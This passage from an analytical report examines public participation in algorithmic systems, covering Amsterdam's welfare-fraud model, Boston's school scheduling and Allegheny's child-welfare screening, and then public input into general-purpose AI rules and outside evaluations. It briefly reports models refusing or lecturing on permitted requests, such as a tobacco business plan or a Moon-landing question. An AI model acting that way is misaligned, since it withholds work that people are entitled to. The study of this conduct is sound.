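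Another common test measures how often a flag is wrong. On that test the same model treated Dutch applicants worse, because 39.6 per cent of their flags were wrong, compared with 33.3 per cent for non-Dutch applicants. Both results hold because the model flagged 53 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and only 35 per cent of Dutch ones. It therefore wrongly flagged a larger share of non-Dutch applicants, even though each of their flags was more likely to be right. To choose between the tests, the city had to judge which harm mattered more, and recipients had as much reason as the data scientists to have a view on that.

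The first model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. To correct this, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases that staff had judged worth investigating counted less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more if the applicant had a Western one. For the other cases, the city did the reverse. This removed most of the gap by nationality but widened the gap between full-time parents and everyone else.

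| Who chose the applications | Groups more likely to face a wrong flag |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First model, in tests | Men and non-Dutch nationals |
| Corrected model, in tests | Men, with little difference by nationality |
| Corrected model, in the live pilot | Women and Dutch nationals |

The live pilot ran in 2023, from April to August according to the city and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The model was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

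That gap is weaker evidence of bias than it sounds, because there were so few applications. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men. A 22 per cent gap would then mean wrongly flagging 80 men and about 98 women. Even if the model treated both groups alike, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about 15 per cent of the time. The city's evaluation also found the bias analysis inconclusive. But officials had made preventing discrimination a condition of continuing, and de Koning said they could not "definitely" rule it out.

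### Did the model beat the caseworkers?

Accounts of the model's performance contradict each other. The summary on openresearch.amsterdam says the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. The Pulitzer Center account says it flagged more applicants than before and was no better than a caseworker at picking out the applications that needed scrutiny.

The published analysis supports the journalists. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city released its code and documents as soon as they asked. Privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so officials ran the journalists' tests on the real records and returned the totals. These showed that investigations had increased while the chance that an investigation was justified had barely changed, so the number of false positives can't have fallen. For example, if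 investigations rise from 100 to 150 and half are unjustified throughout, the number of unjustified ones rises from 50 to 75.

The city may have meant something else by "better". In the same example, the number of faulty applications found also rises from 50 to 75, which an official could reasonably count as an improvement. The claim may also come from earlier tests, in which the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. In its entry for *Researchworthiness* in the national Algorithm Register, the city says the model is better than staff at judging which applications to investigate, but it describes the pilot as still in progress.

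The pilot had no ideal comparison because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' first check, so the city could not see what they would have done with the same applications. The journalists also had to trust the city's totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier data. The journalists think there were too many investigations because the cut-off was too low, which would have been easy to fix. They found it harder to explain why the bias reversed.

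### What recipients got when it stopped

Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who had been advising the city, recommended in early November 2023 that it end the project. Later that month, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias" and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. The city council agreed to his decision in April 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost about €535,000.

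The summary on openresearch.amsterdam says participation played a "crucial role" in developing Smart Check and suggests that the Participation Council's concerns, which politicians shared, ultimately led to the project's end. The council clearly influenced which variables the model used. It is doubtful that the council caused the city to stop, because the city carried on for 20 months after the council's advice and stopped about three months after a disappointing pilot. If the pilot had gone well, officials would probably have continued. De Koning and others wanted perhaps another year of testing even after it went badly. The council may have contributed indirectly to the decision to stop by making discrimination a prominent objection before the results came in, but only the politicians who decided could say whether that influenced them.

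Stopping the model did not give recipients what they had asked for. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the council, and other advocates wanted benefits that kept up with the cost of living, less paperwork when people's circumstances changed, and less distrust from the city. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. That would have changed the aim from catching overpayments to correcting underpayments.

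The city went back to relying on caseworkers, although its own analysis had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, objects that this was also a choice to use a biased process. Van der Vliet doesn't defend the caseworkers, and says the council had always called the existing system discriminatory. As of June 2025, the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on the caseworkers' biases.

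Some of the city's later plans are closer to what recipients wanted. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Raadsinformatiebrief Afdoening motie*, an unfinished draft of a letter to city councillors, proposes measuring whether people feel that welfare staff treat them properly. It also proposes handling an application as a request for help rather than mainly as something to check. However, the letter answers a motion about racism and discrimination in the city's own organisation, so it is not evidence that the advice on Smart Check had a delayed effect.

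The city council abolished the Participation Council on 24 January 2024, soon after the pilot ended, as the city's executive had proposed in December. According to the official notice (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024), an evaluation had found that the arrangement was not working properly. The notice doesn't mention Smart Check, and the timing alone does not prove a connection.

A year later the city set up a successor council under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025). The executive must explicitly consider the new council's advice if it arrives on time, but does not have to follow it, so the new council could not have stopped Smart Check either. The executive also appoints the members and may not choose anyone who sat on the old council. The stated reason is to give other people a turn, but the rule also excludes everyone who opposed the model as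 a council member.

### Boston's school start times

Boston consulted far more people than Amsterdam did, but it did not ask them about the change that later made them angry. In 2017 the district's 125 schools opened at roughly 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30, so one bus could serve several schools. About three-quarters of high-school students started at or before 8:00, although teenagers do better with later starts. A third of elementary pupils finished after 4:00, and some went home in the dark.

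The district surveyed 6,365 parents and 2,102 school staff, asking them to rate 11 possible start times, from 7:00 to 9:30, on a scale from "strongly dislike" to "strongly like". Boston Public Schools' *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), slides for the School Committee that governs the district, reports that about 20,000 people were engaged. Around half of that number were website visits.

Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built the scheduling software. They turned the survey ratings into a satisfaction score and calculated what it would cost to raise it (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2018, *From School Buses to Start Times*). Most people wanted a start between 8:00 and 8:30, but one extra point of satisfaction could require dozens more buses and tens of millions of dollars. Parents at the same school also disagreed. At one elementary school that started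 at 7:30, only 17 per cent chose that time as their favourite, but no other time suited everyone. Schools with more disadvantaged students had lower response rates, so a schedule that maximised the score might also have favoured better-off families.

The survey therefore helped to persuade the district not to maximise parents' preferences. It took broader aims from its meetings instead: later starts for high schools, earlier finishes for elementary schools, priority for schools with many special-needs pupils, and lower bus costs, with the savings going to classrooms. It wanted to achieve all of these fairly. The software looked for the schedule with the lowest total of

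Σ *c*(*S*, *t*) + Σ *c*(*S*, *t*, *S*′, *t*′)

where the first term is the cost of starting school *S* at time *t*, and the second covers pairs of schools, because one bus can serve both only if their times are far enough apart. These "costs" include anything the district wants to avoid, and the district decides how much weight each one gets.

The new schedule would have done much better than the old one by these measures. The share of high-school students starting before 8:00 would have fallen from 74 to 6 per cent, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 from 33 to 15 per cent. About 54 per cent of students in each major racial group would have started between 8:00 and 9:00. Under the old schedule, that was the most common slot only for white students. But 84 per cent of schools would have had to change their times, and the change would have been two hours or more at 17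 elementary schools.

A larger penalty for disruption would have changed the schedule. Suppose moving a school's start time from 9:30 to 7:15 saves $200,000 a year on buses, and moving it to 8:30 saves $120,000. If the software counts only the savings, it chooses 7:15. If it also subtracts $1,200 for each minute of change, 7:15 scores $38,000 and 8:30 scores $48,000, so it chooses 8:30. Parents could have helped decide how large the penalty should be.

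### From approval to retreat in 16 days

The School Committee approved the policy on 6 December 2017. Families learned their own schools' times the following evening, about nine months before the change was due. WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) describes a three-year-old whose school would have moved from 8:30 to 7:15. In the Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018), a father at another school, which faced a move from 9:30 to 7:15, complained that other parents remembered only general survey questions, such as whether they would favour an earlier start. The district's slides show that the survey did ask about specific times, but families rated those times before they knew which one their own school would get.

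Nearly 9,000 people signed a petition against the plan, and civil rights groups, including the Boston branch of the NAACP, also objected. The MIT team noticed that most critics at a packed committee meeting came from wealthier parts of the city, which might suggest that they were defending an advantage. But *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) quotes the civil rights groups' argument that parents of colour were more likely to have low-paid jobs with inflexible hours. These parents would struggle with a school day that ended at 1:15 or 1:55, and after-school care for two children could cost more than $700 a month. The district had measured fairness by comparing start times between racial groups. The objectors were pointing out that the same start time can be much harder on one family than another, so the district's measure was a poor proxy for what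 families needed.

Five city councillors asked the district to reconsider, and Michelle Wu, the council's president, said she would vote against its budget if the plan went ahead. On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, shelved the plan. He wrote to families that it had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended", according to GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision To Change Start Times* (2017). The protest almost certainly caused his decision, because the committee had approved the policy unanimously, Chang still called it sound in the first days of the protest, and no new evidence about sleep or buses appeared in between.

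The district kept the new bus routes, which saved it $3 million to $5 million a year, so it could still pursue its aim of cutting costs where that did not disturb family schedules. The old start times stayed, even though Chang said they contained "institutional inequities" (WHDH, *Boston schools cancel new start times amid pushback*). In March 2019, opposition from parents was still blocking the wider plan (Education Week, 2019).

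Better consultation might have saved the schedule. In *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019), the legal scholar Ellen Goodman argues that families should have been able to try out the model and change its priorities before the district announced a schedule. They might then have chosen more stability and less equity. She also accepts that too many families may have found the change unacceptable, however well the district explained it.

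San Francisco offers some support for her first suggestion. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) describes how modellers there built tools that let parents, principals and administrators compare schedules and see the trade-offs. The city changed the times of all its schools in 2021. But that account comes from researchers who develop such tools, and San Francisco may have needed less drastic changes or had less organised opponents. One success and one failure are not enough to show that the tools caused the different outcomes.

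### Allegheny County's family screening tool

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone phones to report possible child neglect, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. The tool gives the screener a score from 1 to 20, based on county records such as earlier reports, time in jail and mental-health treatment. The score reflects how likely the county is to remove a child from the home within two years. Removal is an imperfect proxy for danger because the county's own staff and the courts influence who gets removed. If they have been too quick to take children from poor or Black families, the model can learn to predict more removals from those families.

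The county did more than many deployers. Before the launch, it held public meetings and commissioned an outside ethics review, which supported the tool. The county also published information about how the model worked, but families did not get a vote on whether the county should score them.

In 2022 a team led by Logan Stapleton put that question more directly to 35 people who had experienced the child-welfare system or worked in it, over seven workshops. The participants worried that predictive tools would reinforce existing problems. They suggested using data to support families instead, and also proposed changes that needed little or no technology. Amsterdam's recipients wanted something similar, though 35 people can't represent everyone such tools affect.

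Call screeners have also overruled the tool. A team led by Hao-Fei Cheng found in 2022 that following the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children whom the county investigated. Under the screeners' actual decisions, the gap was 9 points. The county called the comparison hypothetical, because staff can always overrule the score. That is a fair reply about past decisions, but it also means families depend on staff continuing to overrule the tool.

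In 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group published an audit based on county data. They argued that several apparently technical choices were policy choices. Some inputs record whether a person has ever been in jail or had certain kinds of treatment, so parents cannot lower their score by changing their lives. The tool also gives a household the highest score of any child in it. If each child independently had a 10 per cent chance of a high score, a family with three children would have a 27 per cent chance (1 − 0.9³) of being labelled high-risk. Children in one home share many of the same records, so the family's real chance would be lower.

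The county's general defence is that the score informs a human decision and doesn't replace it. Screeners would have to make that decision anyway, often quickly and with incomplete information. This is a serious argument for giving them some help, but that help could be something other than a prediction of removal, such as a clearer summary of the family's history. The county has revised the model since 2016 and dropped a second score, which predicted whether someone would report the family again. But when the audit appeared, the county was still using the tool for the same purpose, to pick out families for investigation.

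### Did the advice cause the ending?

| | Amsterdam | Boston | Allegheny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed details | Yes, the city removed age and other variables | Yes, the modellers made adjustments after feedback | Yes, the county revised the model |
| Changed aim | No | No | No, though it dropped one of two predictions |
| Abandoned system | Yes, after the pilot | Start times yes, bus routes no | Not by the time of the 2023 audit |
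| Likely cause of the ending | Poor pilot results | Protest and political pressure | It had not ended |

Formal advice probably caused some of the changes in the first row, most clearly in Amsterdam, where the city credits the Participation Council. Showing that advice ended a system is much harder. The Participation Council spoke early and gave detailed reasons, yet the city overruled it. Boston's parents objected after the decision and won in about two weeks. They could threaten to vote against the mayor and councillors, and Wu could threaten the district's budget. Of the five checks for real influence, the power to refuse seems to have mattered most in these two cases. Boston's parents had that power in practice, though no rule gave it to them.

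But the power to refuse did not let them choose a different aim. Both cities went back to arrangements their own officials considered unfair, because no other alternative was ready. Opponents may do better if they prepare a replacement while still objecting. In Boston, that could have been a schedule that changed no school's start time by more than an hour, a limit Wu had already suggested. The MIT team could have run the software again with that limit and shown how many buses it would require and how many teenagers would still have to start before 8:00.

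## Can communities set or check the aims of general-purpose AI models?

Benefit recipients in Amsterdam and parents in Boston knew what the systems they opposed were for, but a general-purpose AI model, also called a foundation model, has no single use. A developer trains it once on a vast collection of text or images, and other organisations often adapt it to write up medical appointments, look for fraud or tutor schoolchildren. In those cases, neither the developer nor the organisation deploying the model controls the whole objective.

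Suppose a history tutor built on a general-purpose model gives pupils a distorted account of their own island. The cause could be the text the model learned from, the examples and rewards the developer used to train it further, or the instructions the tutoring company added. The pupils see only the answer. Their school can ask the company to change its instructions or stop paying for the tutor, but only the developer can retrain the model, and it has millions of other users to consider.

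The model may also change while people are testing it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that the company removed its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026 and automatically moved existing conversations to newer ones. That January, it had shortened the time GPT-5.2 spent thinking before it answered. It shortened the "extended" setting by accident and restored it on 4 February, so a community that tested that setting in late January would have measured the model with less thinking time than OpenAI intended.

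### The participatory ceiling

In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024) reviewed how developers had sought outside input. Methods included paying people to compare answers, asking the public to vote on rules, and "red teaming", in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave. In most cases the developer alone decided what to do with the results. Suresh and colleagues argue that a "participatory ceiling" limits how far affected communities can shape a model meant to suit everyone.

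They give two reasons for the ceiling. The first is that companies control most of these models and have little incentive to share that control. A partnership with an advocacy group gives critics and regulators more material to use against them, and companies have insisted that they are not liable for what others do with their products. The second reason would apply even if a university or a public body ran the model. People know most about their own circumstances, but a universal model requires them to judge in the abstract. A teacher can say how a tutoring tool would affect her class, but she has much less basis for telling a developer whether an AI should prioritize "being respectful" or "conveying clear intentions".

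Suresh and colleagues therefore want most participation to happen closer to a particular use. They compare the model to the foundation of a house and add two layers above it. The table shows how this might work for software that listens to medical appointments and drafts the doctor's notes.

| Layer | What it contains | Who would decide what |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | The general model | The developer keeps it working and responds to demands from the other layers |
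| Subfloor | Shared data, tests and rules for one field | Patients' organisations pool recordings of different accents and choose which errors to look for |
| Surface | One tool in one place | A clinic's patients and staff decide whether to use the software, and on what terms |

The subfloor is the most original part of the paper's proposal. One clinic would probably have too few recordings of a less common dialect to test the software properly, and fifty clinics working separately would repeat each other's work. A subfloor organisation could also put pressure on the developer. In another of the paper's examples, a journalists' union negotiates payment for the use of its members' articles in training, which a single reporter could not do.

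These examples are hypothetical, though Suresh and colleagues discussed each with an expert in the field. The layers also make it harder to assign responsibility. If the software misinterprets a patient's description of pain, the clinic, the patients' organisations and the developer can each blame one of the others. A model adapted for medicine still inherits faults from the foundation, and patients would have to give up time to find them. Even so, the proposal involves people where they have some power, since a clinic can refuse to buy a tool but hardly anyone outside the developer can stop a model's release.

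### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tried to give the public a say over a general-purpose model itself. They used Constitutional AI, a training method based on a written list of principles called a constitution. A model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and reinforcement learning then makes answers like it more likely. Changing the list should therefore change how the model behaves.

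*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment. The researchers recruited a sample of 1,002 US adults that matched the population by age, gender, income and region. They could not match by race because the survey company did not track it. They also screened out anyone who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and each participant had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one.

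The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because a constitution that only ranks answers could not make the model do that. Participants could therefore influence how an assistant talks, but not what Anthropic builds or whom it sells to.

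To choose among the 275, the researchers used software that sorted participants into two groups according to how they had voted. Each statement's score was

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

and the constitution took the highest-scoring statements until it contained 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. The cut-off came out at 0.723.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this amounts to majority rule, but the formula gives more protection than that to groups the software recognises. Suppose group A has two-thirds of the participants and group B has the rest. If 95 per cent of A and 40 per cent of B support a statement, 77 per cent of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.38 and fails. The objection holds for minorities that the software does not recognise as a group. If wheelchair users made up 3 per cent of each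 group and all of them opposed a statement that everyone else supported, it would still score 0.94.

A national sample can also miss a small community altogether. The United States has about 260 million adults. If 26,000 of them speak a particular language at home, a random sample of 1,002 adults has about a one in ten chance of including any of them.

The public's constitution and Anthropic's overlapped by roughly half. The public put more emphasis on balance and objectivity, and on answers that people with disabilities could use. Its principles also tended to describe what the model should do, while Anthropic's more often described what it should avoid. However, selecting for consensus removed some of the most important disagreements. Suresh and colleagues point out that Anthropic dropped divisive statements, including some on whether the model should put individual or collective good first.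 The public's constitution also had no rule for conflicts between its principles, so the model had to resolve them.

### What the public's model did differently

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the data and the number of training steps, so differences between the models should come from the constitutions. The two models scored about the same on general knowledge (72.3 per cent for the public's model and 72.4 for the other) and on school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2).

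The models differed most clearly on a test of social bias, which measures how often a model relies on a stereotype to answer a question when the text does not give enough information. The public's model showed less bias on all nine dimensions tested. The reduction was comparatively large for disability, which its constitution mentioned and Anthropic's did not.

Paid raters, who were not the people who had voted, then chatted with both models. They found no clear difference in helpfulness. On harmlessness, the model with Anthropic's principles was ahead by 22 Elo points, which means winning about 53 per cent of comparisons, a lead that was only just statistically significant.

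Some differences showed up only in the models' answers. When the researchers asked whether the Moon landing was faked, the public's model explained at length why scientists accept that it happened, while the other model refused to answer. But the public's model more often declined to answer questions about political opinions.

None of this measures whether the model did what the public asked. Huang and colleagues say they had no direct way to test whether a model follows its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows any particular principle. A lower bias score is consistent with the principle on disability, but the model may still give a wheelchair user a route with steps. To find out, somebody would have to test the model with the people the principle was meant to help.

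### OpenAI asks people to rank answers

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. Few people would read all of it for a survey. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company instead showed about 1,000 people examples of possible behaviour. They lived in 19 countries, with about a third of participants in the United States, and all could read English. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 requests on which reasonable people might disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices.

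OpenAI then asked one of its own models to rank the same answers by applying the Spec. People agreed with this ranking about 80 per cent of the time. If the figure counts pairs of answers, random rankings would have agreed with people half the time, and people disagreed with the model on roughly one of the six pairs in each set. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

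The 80 per cent agreement is weaker evidence of support for the Spec than it seems. OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, and it acknowledges that this training probably affected the rankings. The model's rankings might therefore have matched people's fairly often even without the Spec. Having the same model rank the answers without the Spec would have shown how much of the agreement came from the document.

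OpenAI tried two methods of turning the disagreements into proposals. In one, a model suggested changes to the Spec and kept those that brought its rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as what people would want when someone hints at suicide, but could not have read the responses of a much larger group.

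Staff then decided which proposals to accept. They considered safety policy, changes already under way, and dangers that participants had not been asked to think about, such as large-scale political manipulation using ChatGPT. This caution is reasonable, since someone judging a single persuasive message cannot see the effect of a million of them. But OpenAI did not take its final proposals back to the participants, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised them. The company also says that proposals to change rules with higher authority in the Spec were less likely to succeed.

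### What has survived in the current documents

OpenAI did change its Spec, and its release notes for 12 September 2025 mention "several other improvements based on public input", along with clearer wording in the sections on safety limits and objectivity. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the changes included the guidelines on political content. OpenAI divided the proposals into clarifications, which make an existing principle easier to understand, and changes of principle. It adopted some, put off others and rejected the rest. To judge how far the public influenced the document, an outsider would need a record that matches each proposal to the sentence it changed, which Mushkani's ledger is meant to provide.

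The later updates, in October and December 2025 and August 2026, dealt mainly with mental health, teenagers, and how models should describe their own limits, and the notes do not credit a public exercise for them. In January 2026, OpenAI's researchers published a further experiment, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). They collected people's reasons for preferring one answer to another and turned them into scoring guides, which predicted rankings that the researchers had held back. The data are public, so a community group could use the method to compare models by its own criteria.

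OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* bases the document on five values, including faithfulness to human intent and human agency. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions line by line in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. The public's 2025 contributions have therefore probably survived, at least in spirit.

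The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec does not give the public a role in writing it. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Spec and trains the models, developers direct their own applications within the Spec's limits, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer. A patient whose clinic uses the model to write notes may have none of these roles. Under care, one of the five values, models are supposed to attend to the circumstances of people affected by their work. This offers some protection, but the model still judges what those people need.

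Anthropic's experiment had a smaller visible effect. When the company released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said the research had led it to add a principle on disability rights to their constitution. In January 2026 it replaced its list of principles with a much longer document that explains the reasoning behind the behaviour it wants. It is therefore hard to tell whether the one principle that came from the public carried over into the text that governs current models.

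### What a published specification lets outsiders test

Without a published standard, a community can show that an assistant behaves badly but not that the developer intended something else. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that a public target lets people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". For example, under the Spec, a model should help with a business plan for a tobacco company without first demanding an ethical justification. Anyone can test this by making the request, and if the model lectures them, they have found a fault. A health charity that thinks the model should lecture disagrees with the rule itself, so training the model to follow the rule more closely would make matters worse from the charity's point of view.

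OpenAI has also released a set of test cases that covers as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a few examples each. A community can take a rule from the Spec, such as objectivity, and write its own cases for it. An overall score can't replace those cases because it can hide failures on a single topic. If ten of a test's 500 cases concern Hawaiian history, a model that gets only those ten wrong still scores 98 per cent.

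This kind of test can't check some of the promises in the Spec. OpenAI says it aims to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time in the app that does the user no good. That promise is about training, and as with delivery platforms and their margins, an answer that serves the user often serves the company too. Internal records of how OpenAI judges its updates would be better evidence.

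Other promises cover only some uses of the model. OpenAI promises never to use its own hidden instructions to undermine the model's objectivity in ChatGPT and its other products. This promise does not bind other developers, such as a travel agency or a welfare office, that build on the same model. Under the Spec's "chain of command", which sets the order in which a model must obey instructions, a developer's instructions rank above a user's. Communities therefore need to see the developer's instructions as well as the Spec, but developers seldom publish them.

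A failed test is also ambiguous. OpenAI writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to about three months ahead, so the model may not yet have been trained to match it. The model may also have learned the wrong lesson in training, or one that does not carry over to unusual situations. A group that finds a fault should record the date and the model's name, then repeat the test a few months later.

The Spec may have become a little harder to test. Its October 2026 version drops much of the detailed guidance on style, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little help with difficult cases, which are the most useful to test.

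### Tests designed by communities

Teachers in Hawai'i have a practical reason to check what chatbots say about their islands, since the state requires public schools to teach Hawaiian language and culture. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) held four workshops with 22 public-school educators on O'ahu. In one example, ChatGPT wrote that Hawaiians had at first welcomed Captain James Cook, that tensions grew, and that his visit "ended tragically" with his death in 1779. It left out that Cook had tried to kidnap a ruling chief and that his crew brought diseases that killed thousands of Hawaiians.

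An ordinary fact-check might well miss the fault in that answer, which lies in what it omits and whose tragedy it describes. The educators proposed tools that would identify an answer's sources, show whether it reflected Western or Native Hawaiian accounts, and flag problems. They asked for a source's "genealogy", not just a web link, because in Hawaiian practice it matters who passed knowledge down and to whom. A general-purpose testing tool would probably not include this. The workshops produced designs and did not measure how often ChatGPT gets Hawaiian history wrong.

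The student project by Ojewale and colleagues, which found high satisfaction alongside frequent failure, did measure a deployed product. The researchers gave 26 students a browser extension for two weeks. When a student chose to report a ChatGPT conversation, the extension sent the researchers a link to it, along with the student's purpose and assessment of the result. The researchers counted a failure only if the student's own comments or rating indicated one. Conversations with several exchanges failed 2.5 times as often as those with a single question and answer.

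This result matters for companies that track engagement, because they could read a long conversation as a sign of interest when the student was still trying to get a usable answer. The failure rate is less reliable, because students chose which conversations to report and may have picked the memorable ones, good or bad. They sent 206 reports, while one a day from each student would have produced 364. Another community could still use the tool, because the software is free and a group can replace the questions with its own.

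*Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes a 90-minute workshop at a 2025 research conference in which queer participants audited types of system rather than particular products. Sixteen people split into four groups, and each group considered one scenario: a therapy chatbot for queer young people, a free chatbot that sells advertising based on what users confide, software that removes sexual images, or low-paid workers labelling hateful posts. The groups sorted possible harms by type and traced them back through the system's development.

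All four groups traced harms to how developers had defined the problem and collected the data, which come before the stages that most tests examine. Participants worried about untested therapy chatbots being used by people in crisis, but noted that a chatbot might do more good than harm for someone in a hostile home, where seeing a therapist could be dangerous. Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that the participants had technical backgrounds, that the groups had half an hour for their analysis, and that the shared worksheet may have led them to similar conclusions. The workshop also had no expert audit for comparison, so it cannot show that participants found harms that experts would have missed.

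Using a system can make people either more or less critical of it. In *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people in Glasgow to examine two versions of a search engine built for the study. One matched keywords and often gave poor results, while the other used a language model and gave much more convincing ones. The researchers then secretly manipulated a ranking. Participants had come to trust the better engine and did not notice manipulations. The same could happen with fluent, flattering assistants, so a community test should include some planted errors to check whether its testers are still paying attention.

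None of these four projects had a way to make a developer reply. The students' reports went to a university server, the educators designed tools for their own use, and the queer participants had no particular company to write to. The people involved also had less to bargain with than the drivers in the Uber audits. A teacher who dislikes ChatGPT's account of Cook is one customer among hundreds of millions. A state education department that buys AI tools for every school has more influence, and could require suppliers to pass tests written by its teachers.

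### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers have recently let some outsiders see far more than any community group can. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work on its premises. Each organisation agrees the scope of its work with OpenAI, which can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

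These arrangements give evaluators evidence they cannot get from a model's outputs, including conversations with staff. Some of the conditions are reasonable, because a model's weights and the details of its security are valuable to thieves. But evaluators who must agree on their questions with the company in advance may never ask the ones that would embarrass it most, and those who hope to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism. OpenAI's rules on conflicts of interest and dispute resolution may reduce that risk.

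OpenAI describes the remit as alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems, meaning whether models behave as intended and whether the company can prevent or detect dangerous behaviour. The remit does not explicitly include the needs of affected groups. The work could still benefit everyone, including the communities in the projects above, and could uncover a hidden commercial aim or a model that treats one group worse. But "as intended" takes the developer's intentions as the standard. An evaluator could confirm that a model follows its specification perfectly and have no reason to ask whether Hawaiian teachers or benefit claimants would have written that specification differently.

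Communities without their own staff at OpenAI could still gain something from this access by giving an embedded evaluator a few tests to run and questions to ask. They could ask, for example, whether the company measures errors by dialect and what it did with the results. The evaluator would report the answers while keeping the company's secrets. OpenAI or Anthropic would have to accept such questions as within scope, and somebody would have to decide which communities' questions came first.

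### Who should write the rules?

OpenAI argues for a central standard partly because, if every deployer invented its own rules, people could not know what to expect from one assistant to the next, and researchers would have no common standard to criticise. It also argues that making models more intelligent will not settle what the rules should be, because "helpful and safe" involves choices between values. Somebody has to write those choices down in a form that others can dispute. Some limits also have to apply everywhere, because a local vote to let a model help build weapons would endanger people who had no part in the vote.

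OpenAI adds that it keeps the compulsory rules few and makes most of the Spec a set of defaults, which developers and users can change. This partly answers the complaint that one company is imposing its values on everyone, but less so for people who are neither developers nor users. A landlord using the model, for example, could switch off a default that would have protected a tenant.

Critics mostly accept that a model needs rules, but object to who has authority over them. Bondre, in an essay for the Technical University of Munich's institute for AI ethics, warns that organisations can carry out superficial engagement mainly to legitimise technology they have already decided to build. Funding, careers and deadlines are all tied to delivering the project, so a consultation is very unlikely to lead to its cancellation. Both companies' exercises fall short by this standard. Participants could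 comment on a model's conversational manner and its treatment of sensitive subjects, but had no say in the decision to build it, the choice of training data or the business that pays for it.

The evidence for the charge of legitimising is mixed. OpenAI published its data and its doubts, including about whether a partly automated process was legitimate enough, and a company that only wanted cover would have had little reason to do so. Huang and colleagues likewise listed the decisions they had made on participants' behalf. But a company can be sincere about an experiment and still benefit from the impression that the public wrote its rules. According to OpenAI, anyone at the company may propose a change to the Spec, and a broad set of internal teams approves it.

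Developers could give public input some authority without submitting the whole document to a vote. OpenAI, for example, could promise in advance to adopt any change to a default that wins an agreed level of support in every major group of participants, or to publish its reasons for refusing. The promise would not cover hard safety limits. It suits defaults because a mistaken one does limited damage when users can override it and the next round of public input can reverse it. The groups would have to include people on whom deployers use the model, as well as people who use it themselves.
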